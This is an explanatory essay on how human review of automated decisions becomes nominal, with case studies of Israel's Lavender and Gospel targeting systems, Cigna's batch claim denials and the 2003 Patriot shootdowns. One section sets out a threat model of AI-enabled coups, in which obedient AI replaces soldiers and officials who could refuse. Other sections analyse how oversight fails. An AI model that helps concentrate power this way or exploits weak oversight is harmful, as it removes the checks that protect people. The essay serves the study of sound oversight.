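# Nominal human review: when people still approve machine decisions but can no longer stop them

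## Why the number of people involved is not the same as their power to stop an action

Many institutions use decision-support systems, software that proposes or ranks actions but leaves the formal decision to a person. An officer signs off a target that a program has picked, a caseworker confirms a suspicion of benefit fraud, and a doctor accepts or rejects a machine's reading of a scan. The reviewer is the person whose approval a rule or procedure requires. Lawmakers treat reviewers as a safeguard, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of every AI system it classes as high-risk.

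Human review is a safeguard only if the reviewer has a working veto, meaning they can notice a bad action, refuse it and have the refusal stop it. Reviewers can lose that ability while keeping their jobs and system access and still signing approvals. The review is then nominal, or rubber-stamping, because someone performs and records it but it would not stop a bad action. The difference is hard to tell from outside, since the same number of people work in the same offices and the file shows an approval for every case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by twenty researchers from computer science, psychology and law, warns that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of human control, making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

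### The need for other people's cooperation

Nominal review does harm whenever it lets a wrong decision through, but it is also a political concern. A ruler cannot make arrests, collect taxes or fight a war alone. Soldiers, officials and technicians do the work, and each of them can refuse, stall or go to a journalist. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that even dictators depend on others and that this dependence spreads power through a society. They call people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders "a crucial check on power". For example, anyone who wants to stage a coup today has to persuade some soldiers to take part. That rarely works in mature democracies, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too.

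If AI could do the work of soldiers and civil servants, a head of state could replace those who might refuse with systems that obey one person, and would then have no one to persuade. Davidson and his co-authors acknowledge that this would require AI much more capable than any that existed in April 2025, when they wrote, and that armies and ministries would have to deploy it widely.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson points out that depending on other people restrains a would-be autocrat even before anyone refuses to cooperate. Supporters need an ideology or justification to rally behind, so the leader cannot seize power too brazenly. Davidson mentions Ghana, where a military government gave way to a more democratic one after discontent spread through much of society. The officers had the guns, but they needed other people's cooperation for the country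 to function.

The same interview gives a reason not to rely on headcounts. Davidson follows Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups as a contest over expectations. Nobody in an army wants to end up fighting on the losing side, so plotters try to make each officer believe that all the others have already joined. One tactic is to call the senior commanders into a room and announce that everyone present has agreed. If nobody objects, each commander takes the silence as a sign that the others support the coup, and it can go ahead even though everyone in the room could have refused. Davidson thinks that a tenth of the forces can be enough when the rest do nothing.

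Requiring many people to approve an action does not necessarily give them the power to stop it. Forethought suggests, for instance, having several officials approve any order to a large group of autonomous weapons, which could preserve some of the check on power that comes from needing people's cooperation. However, a soldier who refuses to carry out an order withholds labor that the commander must replace. When machines do the work and a reviewer refuses to approve it, the commander may need only a different signatory, or a rule that lets the action proceed without one. A safeguard that counts approvals can therefore be met even when the people giving them have no way to stop the action.

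### In the loop and on the loop

Debates about human control usually classify arrangements by the person's role. A system with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves the action, while a system with a human on the loop acts by itself as a person watches and may intervene. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives a reason to doubt most people's first guess, that a human in the loop has more control.

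Baum and Laux define "in the loop" and "on the loop" by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution, so they work as a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but they can step in to prevent, change or override them, so they work as a switch. This distinction falls between levels 5 and 6 of an older scale of automation that engineers still use. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. On the scale, this is one more step up in machine authority, but Baum and Laux see it as a change in the kind of role the human has.

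A person can meet the definition of a gate without thinking about the decision. If a clerk must click "approve" on every case and always does, the process can't continue without the clerk, who is therefore fully in the loop. Yet every recommendation goes through, exactly as it would if the software ran alone. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate however routine it has become, but they deny that the clerk is an overseer. An overseer, in their account, must have systematic preparation and be in a position to monitor the system consciously and intervene where necessary, so as to reduce the risks substantially.

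Suppose a system issues 1,000 recommendations a week, 20 of them bad, and a clerk must approve each one before it takes effect. The clerk approves all 1,000. In a second office, an identical system acts without approval, but a trained supervisor watches it with live information and a working stop control, and halts 12 of the 20 bad actions. The first system needs a person for every action, yet only the supervisor of the second prevents any bad ones.

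This is partly because a gate is part of the process it is supposed to check. Baum and Laux observe that a person who has to act for the process to function is an actor within it, which brings conflicts of interest and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation, or to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, despite other evidence. Careful checking at a gate also holds up the queue, and the people waiting will notice.

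On-the-loop oversight also has weaknesses. People struggle to stay alert when they watch a system instead of doing the work themselves, an old finding about automation that Baum and Laux take from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Some processes also run too fast to correct. A car's emergency braking is over before a human could intervene, so a person can only adjust its settings beforehand. Someone who reads the logs a week later can change future decisions but can't prevent an arrest that has already happened. A gate, by contrast, prevents the system from acting while the reviewer is asleep. We therefore can't conclude that on-the-loop arrangements are generally safer. Baum and Laux's conceptual argument establishes that they can give more control, even though they sound weaker, but not how often they do.

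### Error-catching and refusal

So far, "bad actions" has covered both a program's mistakes and unlawful uses of a program that works correctly, and a reviewer might need to stop either. In a hypothetical police ministry, a program searches phone records and camera footage to produce a daily list of people to arrest, which an officer must sign. Today's list includes a baker, because the program has confused him with a burglar of the same name. It also includes a newspaper editor, whom the program has correctly identified as the publisher of an article that angered the minister. No law makes the article a crime, so nobody may lawfully arrest her for it.

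Striking out the baker is error-catching, which means stopping an action because the system got the facts wrong. Striking out the editor is refusal, where the officer stops an action that is unlawful or illegitimate even if the system got the facts right. An officer who checks every identity perfectly will save the baker but still approve the action against the editor.

The officer also needs different information in the two cases. Catching the mistake about the baker takes a date of birth or a photograph, while refusing the editor's arrest takes knowledge of the law and of why her name is on the list. The minister gains nothing from jailing the wrong man and has no reason to resist that correction, but wants the editor in a cell. Better software will put fewer people like the baker on the list, but it will not protect people like the editor. It might even make matters worse for them, since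 an officer who has not found a mistake in a year has little reason to read closely. Real cases sometimes involve both problems (a risk score that is unfair to one neighbourhood may be both inaccurate and unlawful), but the distinction matters a great deal for who can seize or abuse power, because someone who wants to round up opponents wants the names to be correct.

Most experiments on human review measure only error-catching, probably because researchers need an answer key, and it is far easier to plant a wrong answer than to stage an unlawful order from a superior whom the participant fears. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops with a task of this type. Four groups of three people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI model's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers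 each, using a sample solution. That left under 15 seconds per answer. The researchers wanted to learn what reviewers need from an interface, not to measure how many mistakes they catch, so the workshops provide little evidence about success rates. Still, participants only had to look for wrong marks, not decide whether to block a mark that was correct under the grading scheme but that the university had no right to give.

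The theory has a similar emphasis, though a weaker one. Gaube and colleagues list normative judgments about justice and fairness among an overseer's tasks, but they describe effective oversight in terms of handover, where a person takes over from a failing system; error detection; and synergy, where person and machine together do better than either alone. Their idea of error detection covers "inadequate" behaviour as well as inaccurate output, so it could include a discriminatory result. It fits less well when a system has done exactly what the head of the institution wanted, which is why evidence that reviewers catch mistakes is weak evidence that they would refuse in such a case.

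### From four requirements to a chain

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose four requirements that help explain what a reviewer needs to have a working veto. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person meets all four.

- **Causal power** is the power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button does not count, nor does a workplace that ignores the reviewer's input by default. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options". An option that is merely costly, such as halting a production line, is still real.
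- **Epistemic access** is sufficient knowledge of the situation: what the risk is and which action would avert it. Sometimes this includes knowledge of social or legal norms.
- **Self-control** is the ability to choose any of the available courses and follow through. Exhaustion can remove it, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions** means that the reviewer wants to do the job properly. A racist who supervises a university admissions system may have every other qualification and still make the results worse.

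On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. A reviewer whose refusal would change nothing lacks causal power and so is not morally responsible for failing to stop the action, even though their signature on the file makes them look responsible.

The requirement that reviewers have fitting intentions must be applied carefully when the danger comes from their own superiors. Sterz and colleagues define fitting intentions as those that fit the person's role "or some other relevant standard". In the imagined ministry, the minister defines the role, so an officer who signs quickly fits it well. A standard that supports refusal has to come from outside the job description, most obviously from the law.

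The four requirements say what must be true of a reviewer without saying where in the process things go wrong. Following a single bad action across the reviewer's desk gives a chain of five links:

1. The reviewer has time to examine the case.
2. The reviewer judges it independently of the machine's recommendation.
3. The reviewer has information good enough to show that the action is bad.
4. The reviewer is willing to refuse.
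5. The refusal holds, so that the action does not go ahead anyway.

The first three links divide epistemic access into parts that fail for different reasons. Willingness corresponds to fitting intentions and the self-control to act on them. Time also affects self-control, because a tired or rushed person cannot keep attention on the case. The last link is causal power.

Sterz and colleagues describe pressures on each of these. A reviewer with only seconds to react may not learn enough to judge, and in extreme cases may not manage to press the button. The reports about AI-generated targets in Gaza are also largely about time. A judge who sees a high risk score before making up her mind becomes more alert to whatever agrees with it. Baum and Laux's test of independence is whether the person could in principle have formed the same judgment by other means. Automation bias grows when a system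 works well, because attending to something else is then rational, and a long spell without bad consequences can lead to what psychologists call "learned carelessness". A reviewer who has to file a report after every override, and who expects to have no good explanation to put in it, may be unwilling to override the system.

A reasoned refusal stops the action only if every link holds, so the chance of stopping it is the product of the links, each taken given the ones before:

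P(stop) = P(time) × P(independence, given time) × P(information, given both) × P(willingness, given all three) × P(refusal holds, given all four)

Suppose each of the five links in a review process holds with probability 0.8. Out of 100 bad actions, reviewers have time for 80. They judge independently in 64 of those cases, have good enough information in about 51 and are willing to refuse in about 41. The refusal holds in about 33 (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so the process lets two thirds of bad actions through even though no single link is especially weak. Making one link perfect raises the share stopped to only 41 per cent. To stop 90 per cent of bad actions, each link would have to hold about 98 per cent of the time.

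The phrase "given the ones before" matters because the links can be correlated. Suppose reviewers have time in half of all bad cases and would be willing to refuse in half. If the two are unrelated, both hold in 25 cases out of 100. If conscientious reviewers make the time they need, both might hold in 40. If the least hurried office is also the most obedient, both might hold in only 10. Multiplying averages from separate surveys would give 25 in all three situations.

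The same officer's power to stop an arrest can also depend on who is being arrested. Suppose the probabilities for time, independence and information are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 for both the baker and the editor. For the baker, the probabilities that the officer is willing to refuse and that the refusal holds might each be 0.95, so the officer would stop about 58 per cent of such arrests. For the editor, whom the minister wants arrested, both might fall to 0.3, and the officer would stop only about 6 per cent. A test with planted wrong names would detect the higher rate but not the lower one.

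Adding reviewers has a limited effect when they share a weak link. Suppose a police chief can override any refusal and does so nine times in ten. If each of the other four links has a 0.8 probability of holding, a single reviewer stops about 4 per cent of bad actions. If ten reviewers examine each case separately and any one of them has a formal right to block it, at least one will almost certainly refuse. The share of bad actions stopped then rises to just under 10 per cent, and hiring more reviewers cannot raise it above 10 per cent. If the chief lost his power to override, one reviewer alone would stop 41 per cent.

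## Too many decisions for the time available: AI-generated targets in Gaza

A reviewer who has no time to examine a case can't use anything else in the chain. This became a public issue with Israel's bombing of Gaza after October 7, 2023, when Hamas-led fighters killed around 1,200 people in Israel and abducted about 240. Six months later, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that software called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that officers often approved them as targets after a check lasting seconds. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. Both sides agree that people approved the targets, and the dispute is largely about whether their approval was a meaningful check.

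### From a rating to a strike

In earlier wars, the officers said, the army reserved the term "human target" for a senior commander whom it might kill at home even with civilians nearby. Approving one was slow because an officer had to cross-check evidence of the man's role, find his address and know when he was there. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), citing people who had worked on targets in previous wars, adds that staff discussed each case before a legal adviser signed it off. Intelligence staff could do this for a few dozen names. After October 7 the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target, whatever his rank, which meant tens of thousands of people whom Israel had not routinely tracked.

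Lavender was meant to identify militants. According to the officers, engineers gave the software data on known members of Hamas and a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it learned which characteristics they shared. It then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The commander of Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that developed Lavender, had published a book about a similar machine in 2021. His examples of suspicious features include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), a review of the dispute, points out that people in a war zone change phones and move house for ordinary reasons.

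Someone still has to decide how high a rating makes a person a target. The number of people listed changed with that threshold, and 37,000 was its peak. One officer said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the list began to fill with police officers and civil defence workers. Another source said that the training data had included civil defence workers, and that this made the software more likely to pick out civilians who communicated in similar ways.

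About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They judged that the software was right about the person's affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The officers said the army then authorised sweeping use of the lists and asked them to treat Lavender's selection of a person more or less as an order. They no longer had to find out why the software had selected someone or look at the raw intelligence.

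For junior suspects, the only remaining check was that an officer had to confirm that the target was a man, and listening to a voice was enough. The army assumed that the armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target at this stage and checked dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

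That check misses most of the errors B. described. He said the software often went wrong when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, all of whom would pass a check for being male. If, for example, 100 of every 1,000 marked people are not militants and ten of those 100 are women, an officer who performs the check perfectly removes the ten women and approves the 90 men. Listening for a male voice for ten minutes instead of 20 seconds would not catch those 90 errors, because the officer needs to know who is holding the phone. The harm came from the time limit combined with the rule that told officers what to check.

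After B. approved a target, permission to bomb still depended on an examination of "collateral damage", the military term for expected harm to civilians. Officers also entered names into tracking programs, including "Where's Daddy?", which sent an alert when the person entered his family's home. Retellings that present 20 seconds as all the human effort behind a strike therefore go beyond what B. said.

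The officers described the later stages, which could have made up for a hasty approval, as hurried too. +972 Magazine reported that software estimated the number of civilians in a house by reducing its pre-war number of residents by the proportion of the neighbourhood's population that had supposedly left. A house with ten registered residents in a half-empty district counted as holding five people, even if several displaced families were hiding there. In earlier operations, the army had watched houses to check such estimates. Two sources said the army now allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant, though B. recalled the limit falling to five for a while.

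Hours could pass between the alert and the bomb. In one case, officers located a man at home at 8 p.m. and the air force struck at 3 a.m. By then he had moved his family elsewhere, and two other families were in the building. For junior targets, the sources said, the army stopped doing its usual check of who had died in a strike. That saved time, but it removed the evidence that could have shown whether Lavender was still right nine times in ten.

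### Gospel and the end of target shortages

Lavender is easily confused with an older system, Habsora, or "the Gospel". According to Human Rights Watch (2024), the Gospel lists buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender rates people. A suspect's home is also a building, so either system can lead to an attack on it.

Abraham had reported on the Gospel in November 2023, in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*. A former intelligence officer told him that a human would look over the targets before each attack but "need not spend a lot of time on them". A member of the army's targets division said that staff there felt judged by how many targets they generated. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army's AI-based target machine produced 100 targets a day during the May 2021 operation in Gaza, whereas the army had once produced 50 in a year.

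Kochavi's figures count proposed targets, but the number of targets struck also rose. The army said it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the 2023 war, or about 430 a day. In 2021 it had struck 1,500 in 11 days, or about 136 a day. By mid-December 2023 the total had passed 22,000, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The army said it was using AI to select many of these targets and that the Gospel helped reduce civilian casualties.

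Intelligence sources told Abraham that in the earlier operations the air force had run out of targets of military value after a few weeks at 100 to 200 attacks a day. By 2023, a senior official told the *Jerusalem Post* that the army could generate targets faster than it attacked them. An officer who removes a name from a short list may leave the air force with one fewer place to bomb, but on a long list the next name takes its place. A Lavender user said that nobody cared if an attack fell through, since another 36,000 people were waiting. B. said that on days without enough targets, the army lowered its threshold for attacking. Officers could still have saved a particular family by refusing, but they would not have reduced the number of strikes.

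### The army's reply and the attempts to reconcile the accounts

In its statement to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently. According to a longer explanation by the IDF (2024), a trained analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander who was not involved in identifying it decides whether to strike. The IDF says that neither tool may be the sole basis for a target and that its procedures require staff to weigh expected civilian harm separately for each strike.

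Most of this describes what the rules demand, whereas Abraham's sources described what people did. In *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott uses that difference to explain how both sides could be telling the truth. He suggests that the army designed the tools to give analysts a starting point, much like a specialised search engine, but that staff began using them to validate targets in the weeks after October 7. He also notes that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second review.

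The IDF says that it uses no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. This still conflicts with a recording, obtained by +972 Magazine, of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system for finding "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said that the unit ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people make the final decisions. The lecture is good evidence that the unit had such a technique. But he was discussing the 2021 operation, so it is much weaker evidence of how carefully anyone reviewed the system's results two years later.

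Elliott argues that the army acted in haste, citing its own announcements of 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Another scholar estimated that at most 50 military lawyers were on rotation, and from this Elliott guesses that about ten were reviewing targets at any one time. Each lawyer would then have had roughly 17 minutes per target. Elliott finds it implausible that they could exercise careful judgment at that pace, amid national grief and anger. But 17 minutes is about 50 times as long as the 20 seconds in B.'s account, and the first 100 hours came before the reported approval of Lavender's lists. Elliott's figures therefore support the general claim of haste but don't confirm B.'s account.

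A former military lawyer named Cox objected in the comments under the article. He argued that no rule requires a lawyer to review every target, and that Elliott had confused choosing a target with estimating the civilian harm. He also thought that anonymous testimony deserved far more caution. Elliott answered that a third Israeli tool, Fire Factory, appears to merge those two steps. He added that few of the early strikes could have been urgent enough to justify shortened checks, because Israel had no troops inside Gaza to protect then.

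Cox took part in thousands of target reviews late in the American war in Afghanistan, and said that on several occasions his concerns averted strikes that would have killed civilians. His account is evidence that human review of targets can work when the reviewers have expertise and a manageable number of cases. Tal Mimran, an Israeli academic whom Elliott cites, says that Israeli lawyers and commanders also sent back some machine-proposed targets. Without an override rate (the share of recommendations that reviewers reject or change), we can't tell how often this happened.

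Only one of Abraham's sources, B., gave the 20-second figure. The Guardian also printed it, but relied on the same six testimonies, so its report is not independent confirmation. The officers also disagree on the timing. One said that mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, while others said that approval of the lists came after about two weeks and that the tracking lists grew to tens of thousands of names a few weeks later. The officers may have served in different places and seen different parts of the campaign. The figure of 37,000 is the number of people the software marked at its peak. It does not show how many of them officers approved as targets, how many the air force attacked or how many died.

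Later work has not settled the dispute. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published in mid-2024 by the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that the evidence suggested the IDF had favoured speed over accuracy, but that outsiders could not fully test the claims without access to the systems. In January 2025 the IDF (2025) said that a New York Times investigation into the first weeks of the war contained inaccuracies and lacked context.

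In 2026, Abraham and Rachel Szor presented *Naza*, a documentary in which soldiers describe the army's methods, and it won the special jury prize at the Venice film festival. In *“Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system”*, an interview from the same month, the legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak discussed their paper, which argues that using software like Lavender leads to systematic violations of international law. The IDF updated its explanation in October 2026 but did not change its position. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* notes that the 10 per cent error rate comes from an internal check, and no independent auditor has confirmed it.

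### How long 37,000 reviews would take

Completing 37,000 reviews takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 18,500 hours at 30 minutes each. The table shows how many reviewers each total would require if they worked a 12-hour shift every day for two weeks.

| Time per person reviewed | Total hours | Reviewers needed for two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 2 |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 | 19 |
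| 30 minutes | 18,500 | 111 |
| 8 hours | 296,000 | 1,762 |

These workloads are hypothetical, since nobody has shown that officers reviewed the whole list, but they are relevant to an argument made by the system's defenders. In *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*, a 2026 opinion piece, Neustein contends that automation was a mechanical necessity because Israel was racing to free more than 240 hostages while its allies pressed it to finish quickly, a deadline the United States had never faced in Afghanistan. The head of Unit 8200 had made a similar argument in his book, writing that no number of people could produce enough targets by hand.

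If a proper review takes a full day per person, the table shows that the army would have needed 1,762 trained analysts, which an army at war would struggle to find. A half-hour review would take 111 people, and Kochavi had said that the targets division alone included hundreds of officers and soldiers, although they had other work and half an hour might not be enough to trace who was using a phone. Besides the 20-second review and the old procedure, the army had the option of shortening the list or taking longer to work through it. B. recalled superiors shouting for more targets, and the officers' accounts suggest that commanders chose the number of targets first, which then determined the time spent on each.

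One of Abraham's sources defended that choice. He said an officer's time was worth spending on a senior commander, but for a junior militant the army should accept the machine's margin of error and the civilian deaths that came with it. A rough calculation shows what half-hour reviews could have achieved. If one in ten of 37,000 marks is wrong, the list contains 3,700 people who are not militants. If the reviews found 70 per cent of them, 18,500 hours of work would remove 2,590 people from the list, or about seven hours for each person removed.

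The true number of errors could be higher, because an accuracy rate measured at one threshold does not apply to a lower one. Pre-war American and Israeli estimates put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people, according to the Guardian, while Lavender's list had 37,000 names. The comparison is weak evidence by itself, because Lavender also covered Islamic Jihad and the estimates may have been too low, but it is a reason to repeat the sample check whenever the threshold changes.

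### Formal and real authority

Economists modeled this problem long before Lavender existed. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior who has the right to decide but doesn't know enough to use it will often approve what a better-informed subordinate proposes.

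In the model, the two of them must choose one of several projects or do nothing. Some projects are so bad that nobody would pick one blindly. The superior finds out what each project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. A superior who is informed picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate is informed, she accepts his proposal, because their interests overlap enough to make it better on average than doing nothing. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The chances are therefore:

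- the superior decides: E
- the subordinate decides: (1 − E)e
- nothing happens: (1 − E)(1 − e)

With E = 0.6 and e = 0.5, the superior decides 60 per cent of the time and the subordinate 20 per cent. If doubling the superior's workload reduces E to 0.3, she decides 30 per cent of the time and he decides 35 per cent. He then has more real authority than she does, although she keeps her title and her right to overrule him. Aghion and Tirole list overload, urgent decisions and lenient rules among the things that shift real authority downwards, and Abraham's sources described all three.

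E is the chance that the reviewer learns enough about a case to judge it, and e is the chance that the machine has an informed proposal. Software like Lavender rates practically everyone, so e is close to 1 if we count any rating as an informed proposal, and the machine's recommendation settles the outcome with a probability of about 1 − E. Suppose a reviewer needs 30 minutes to become informed about a case but has an average of only 20 seconds per case. The reviewer could then examine one case in 90 properly and would have to approve the rest without doing so. E would be about 0.011, and the software's output would determine almost 99 per cent of the results. A quick check that catches some errors would lower that share, but checking for a man's voice would hardly change it.

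The model also explains why reviewers may look less closely as a machine improves. Let B be what the superior gains from her own favourite project, and let α be the share of B that she gets on average when the subordinate's favourite goes ahead. She chooses her effort to maximise

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − cost(E)

A small increase in E is therefore worth B(1 − αe) to her. If αe is 0.2, because the subordinate is often uninformed or wants different things, extra checking is worth 0.8B. If αe is 0.9, it is worth only 0.1B. Even a perfectly rational reviewer with no automation bias would therefore check less as αe rises. B. described much the same change in his own work, where officers ran fuller checks at first and dropped them once Lavender seemed to be right most of the time.

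But α measures how well the proposals serve the person checking them, not the harm to the man who has borrowed a militant's phone. If an army cares little about killing him, α is close to 1 for the army even when one identification in ten is wrong, and its officers have almost no reason to check. A reviewer's incentive to check depends on the harm mistakes do to the institution, which may be far less than the harm they do to other people.

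Aghion and Tirole's model fits this case only loosely. Their superior approves when she is uninformed because she expects to gain by it, but an institution could instead let any unexamined case lapse. Ten reviewers who each needed half an hour per case could then approve at most 240 cases in a 12-hour day, however many the software proposed. Abraham's sources described the opposite protocol. They said that an officer who did not know whether the machine was right about someone knew that it was right statistically, and went ahead.

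The other difference is that Lavender has no goals of its own, whereas a human subordinate uses real authority to get what he wants. The control that reviewers lose goes to the people who choose the training data, set the threshold and load the names. One source told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 targets to the tracking system in a single day, on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had dropped. Looking back, he saw it as a serious decision and said that nobody at a high level had made it. Under the old procedure, many officers would have had to build and defend a separate case for each person, and any of those officers could have objected.

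### Insurance claims at 1.2 seconds each

Reviewers can be overloaded outside war too. In March 2023 Patrick Rucker of the news organisation The Capitol Forum, with Maya Miller and David Armstrong of ProPublica, published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Cigna, an American health insurer, used a system called PxDx to check whether each treatment on a claim was one the company considered acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. If it was not, the claim went to a company doctor to be turned down. Internal records showed that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that he and his colleagues signed off denials in batches of 50 without opening the patients' files.

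At that speed, 300,000 decisions take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, the work of roughly 70 doctors working full time for the two months. Cigna set this pace itself, under no pressure from an enemy or a hostage crisis, by deciding how many doctors to employ and how many claims to send them. Patients could appeal, which is a real check, but the company expected only about 5 per cent to do so.

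Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx is a simple tool for matching codes, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said the review takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. Reviewing claims after treatment does reduce the harm, though a patient may still face a bill. Cigna's response does not explain what a doctor's signature adds after a 1.2-second review. Patients brought a class action in a federal court in California in July 2023, arguing among other things that their plans had promised them a decision by a medical director. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

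## Crews that deferred to the machine: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Commanders in Gaza and managers at Cigna could have given their reviewers more time, but an air defence crew has less choice because the weapon it must stop is already on its way. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two aircraft from their own side, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Trained operators were at the controls both times, and their equipment allowed them to hold fire.

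### How a Patriot battery came to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station, a van from which two people ran engagements in 2003. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries. The radar follows objects in the sky, and software classifies each one, called a "track", by its flight path and other characteristics. One of these is its response to Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a radio system in which the battery sends a coded signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. If no answer comes, that counts towards classifying the track as hostile. The operators see the classification as a symbol on a screen.

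In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot's software ranks the threats, but an operator must authorise each launch (a human "in the loop"). In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator halts it (a human "on the loop"). In both modes, an operator can still abort a missile in flight.

According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), engineers adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, thinks the logic suited Safeguard because that system would have been used only in a nuclear war, when commanders would accept almost any risk of error. Patriot operates lower, in crowded airspace where tracks are far more often ambiguous. When the Army first deployed Patriot in 1984,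 units had instructions not to use the automatic mode.

That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when crews switched to automatic mode against Iraq's Scud missiles because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through every step. Hawley says that the Army came home very pleased with Patriot and began to rely on automatic mode without good reason. By 2002, official guidance had made automatic mode the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

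The automatic mode also left operators little to do. Hawley calls it mostly "all-or-none", meaning operators could let it run or stop it but had few ways to adjust how it chose targets.

### The loss of the Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003 (22 March in British records, which use Greenwich time), a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared showing an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) flying directly at them. The crew checked for an identification friend or foe (IFF) response, received none and launched, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

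The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, lists eight contributory factors. One was the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile. Programmers had based the definition on the many types of these missiles available worldwide, so it was broad enough to include a Tornado descending to land. The inquiry board thought it should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

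Identification failed both on the aircraft and at the battery. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and no warning appeared in the cockpit. Ground staff had tested its encrypted mode before take-off, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. All coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but the battery had not loaded them.

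The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The British summary calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that the software was in automatic mode.

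Training made the crew less likely to question the symbol. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had completed its training, which covered generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms. The rules of engagement let them fire in self-defence without asking anyone. The Tornado's crew correctly followed the return procedures for aircraft, but the staff who wrote those procedures had not accounted for where the Patriot batteries were.

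The crew's only check on the classification was to look for an IFF response, and the software had already counted the lack of a response as a sign of a missile. The Tornado's broken transponder therefore misled both the crew and the software. To check without relying on the transponder, the crew would have needed to call battalion headquarters or spend time watching the track. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

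The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. With a minute, an operator could have watched the track for thirty seconds and still fired in time, but ten seconds would have left almost no time to question it.

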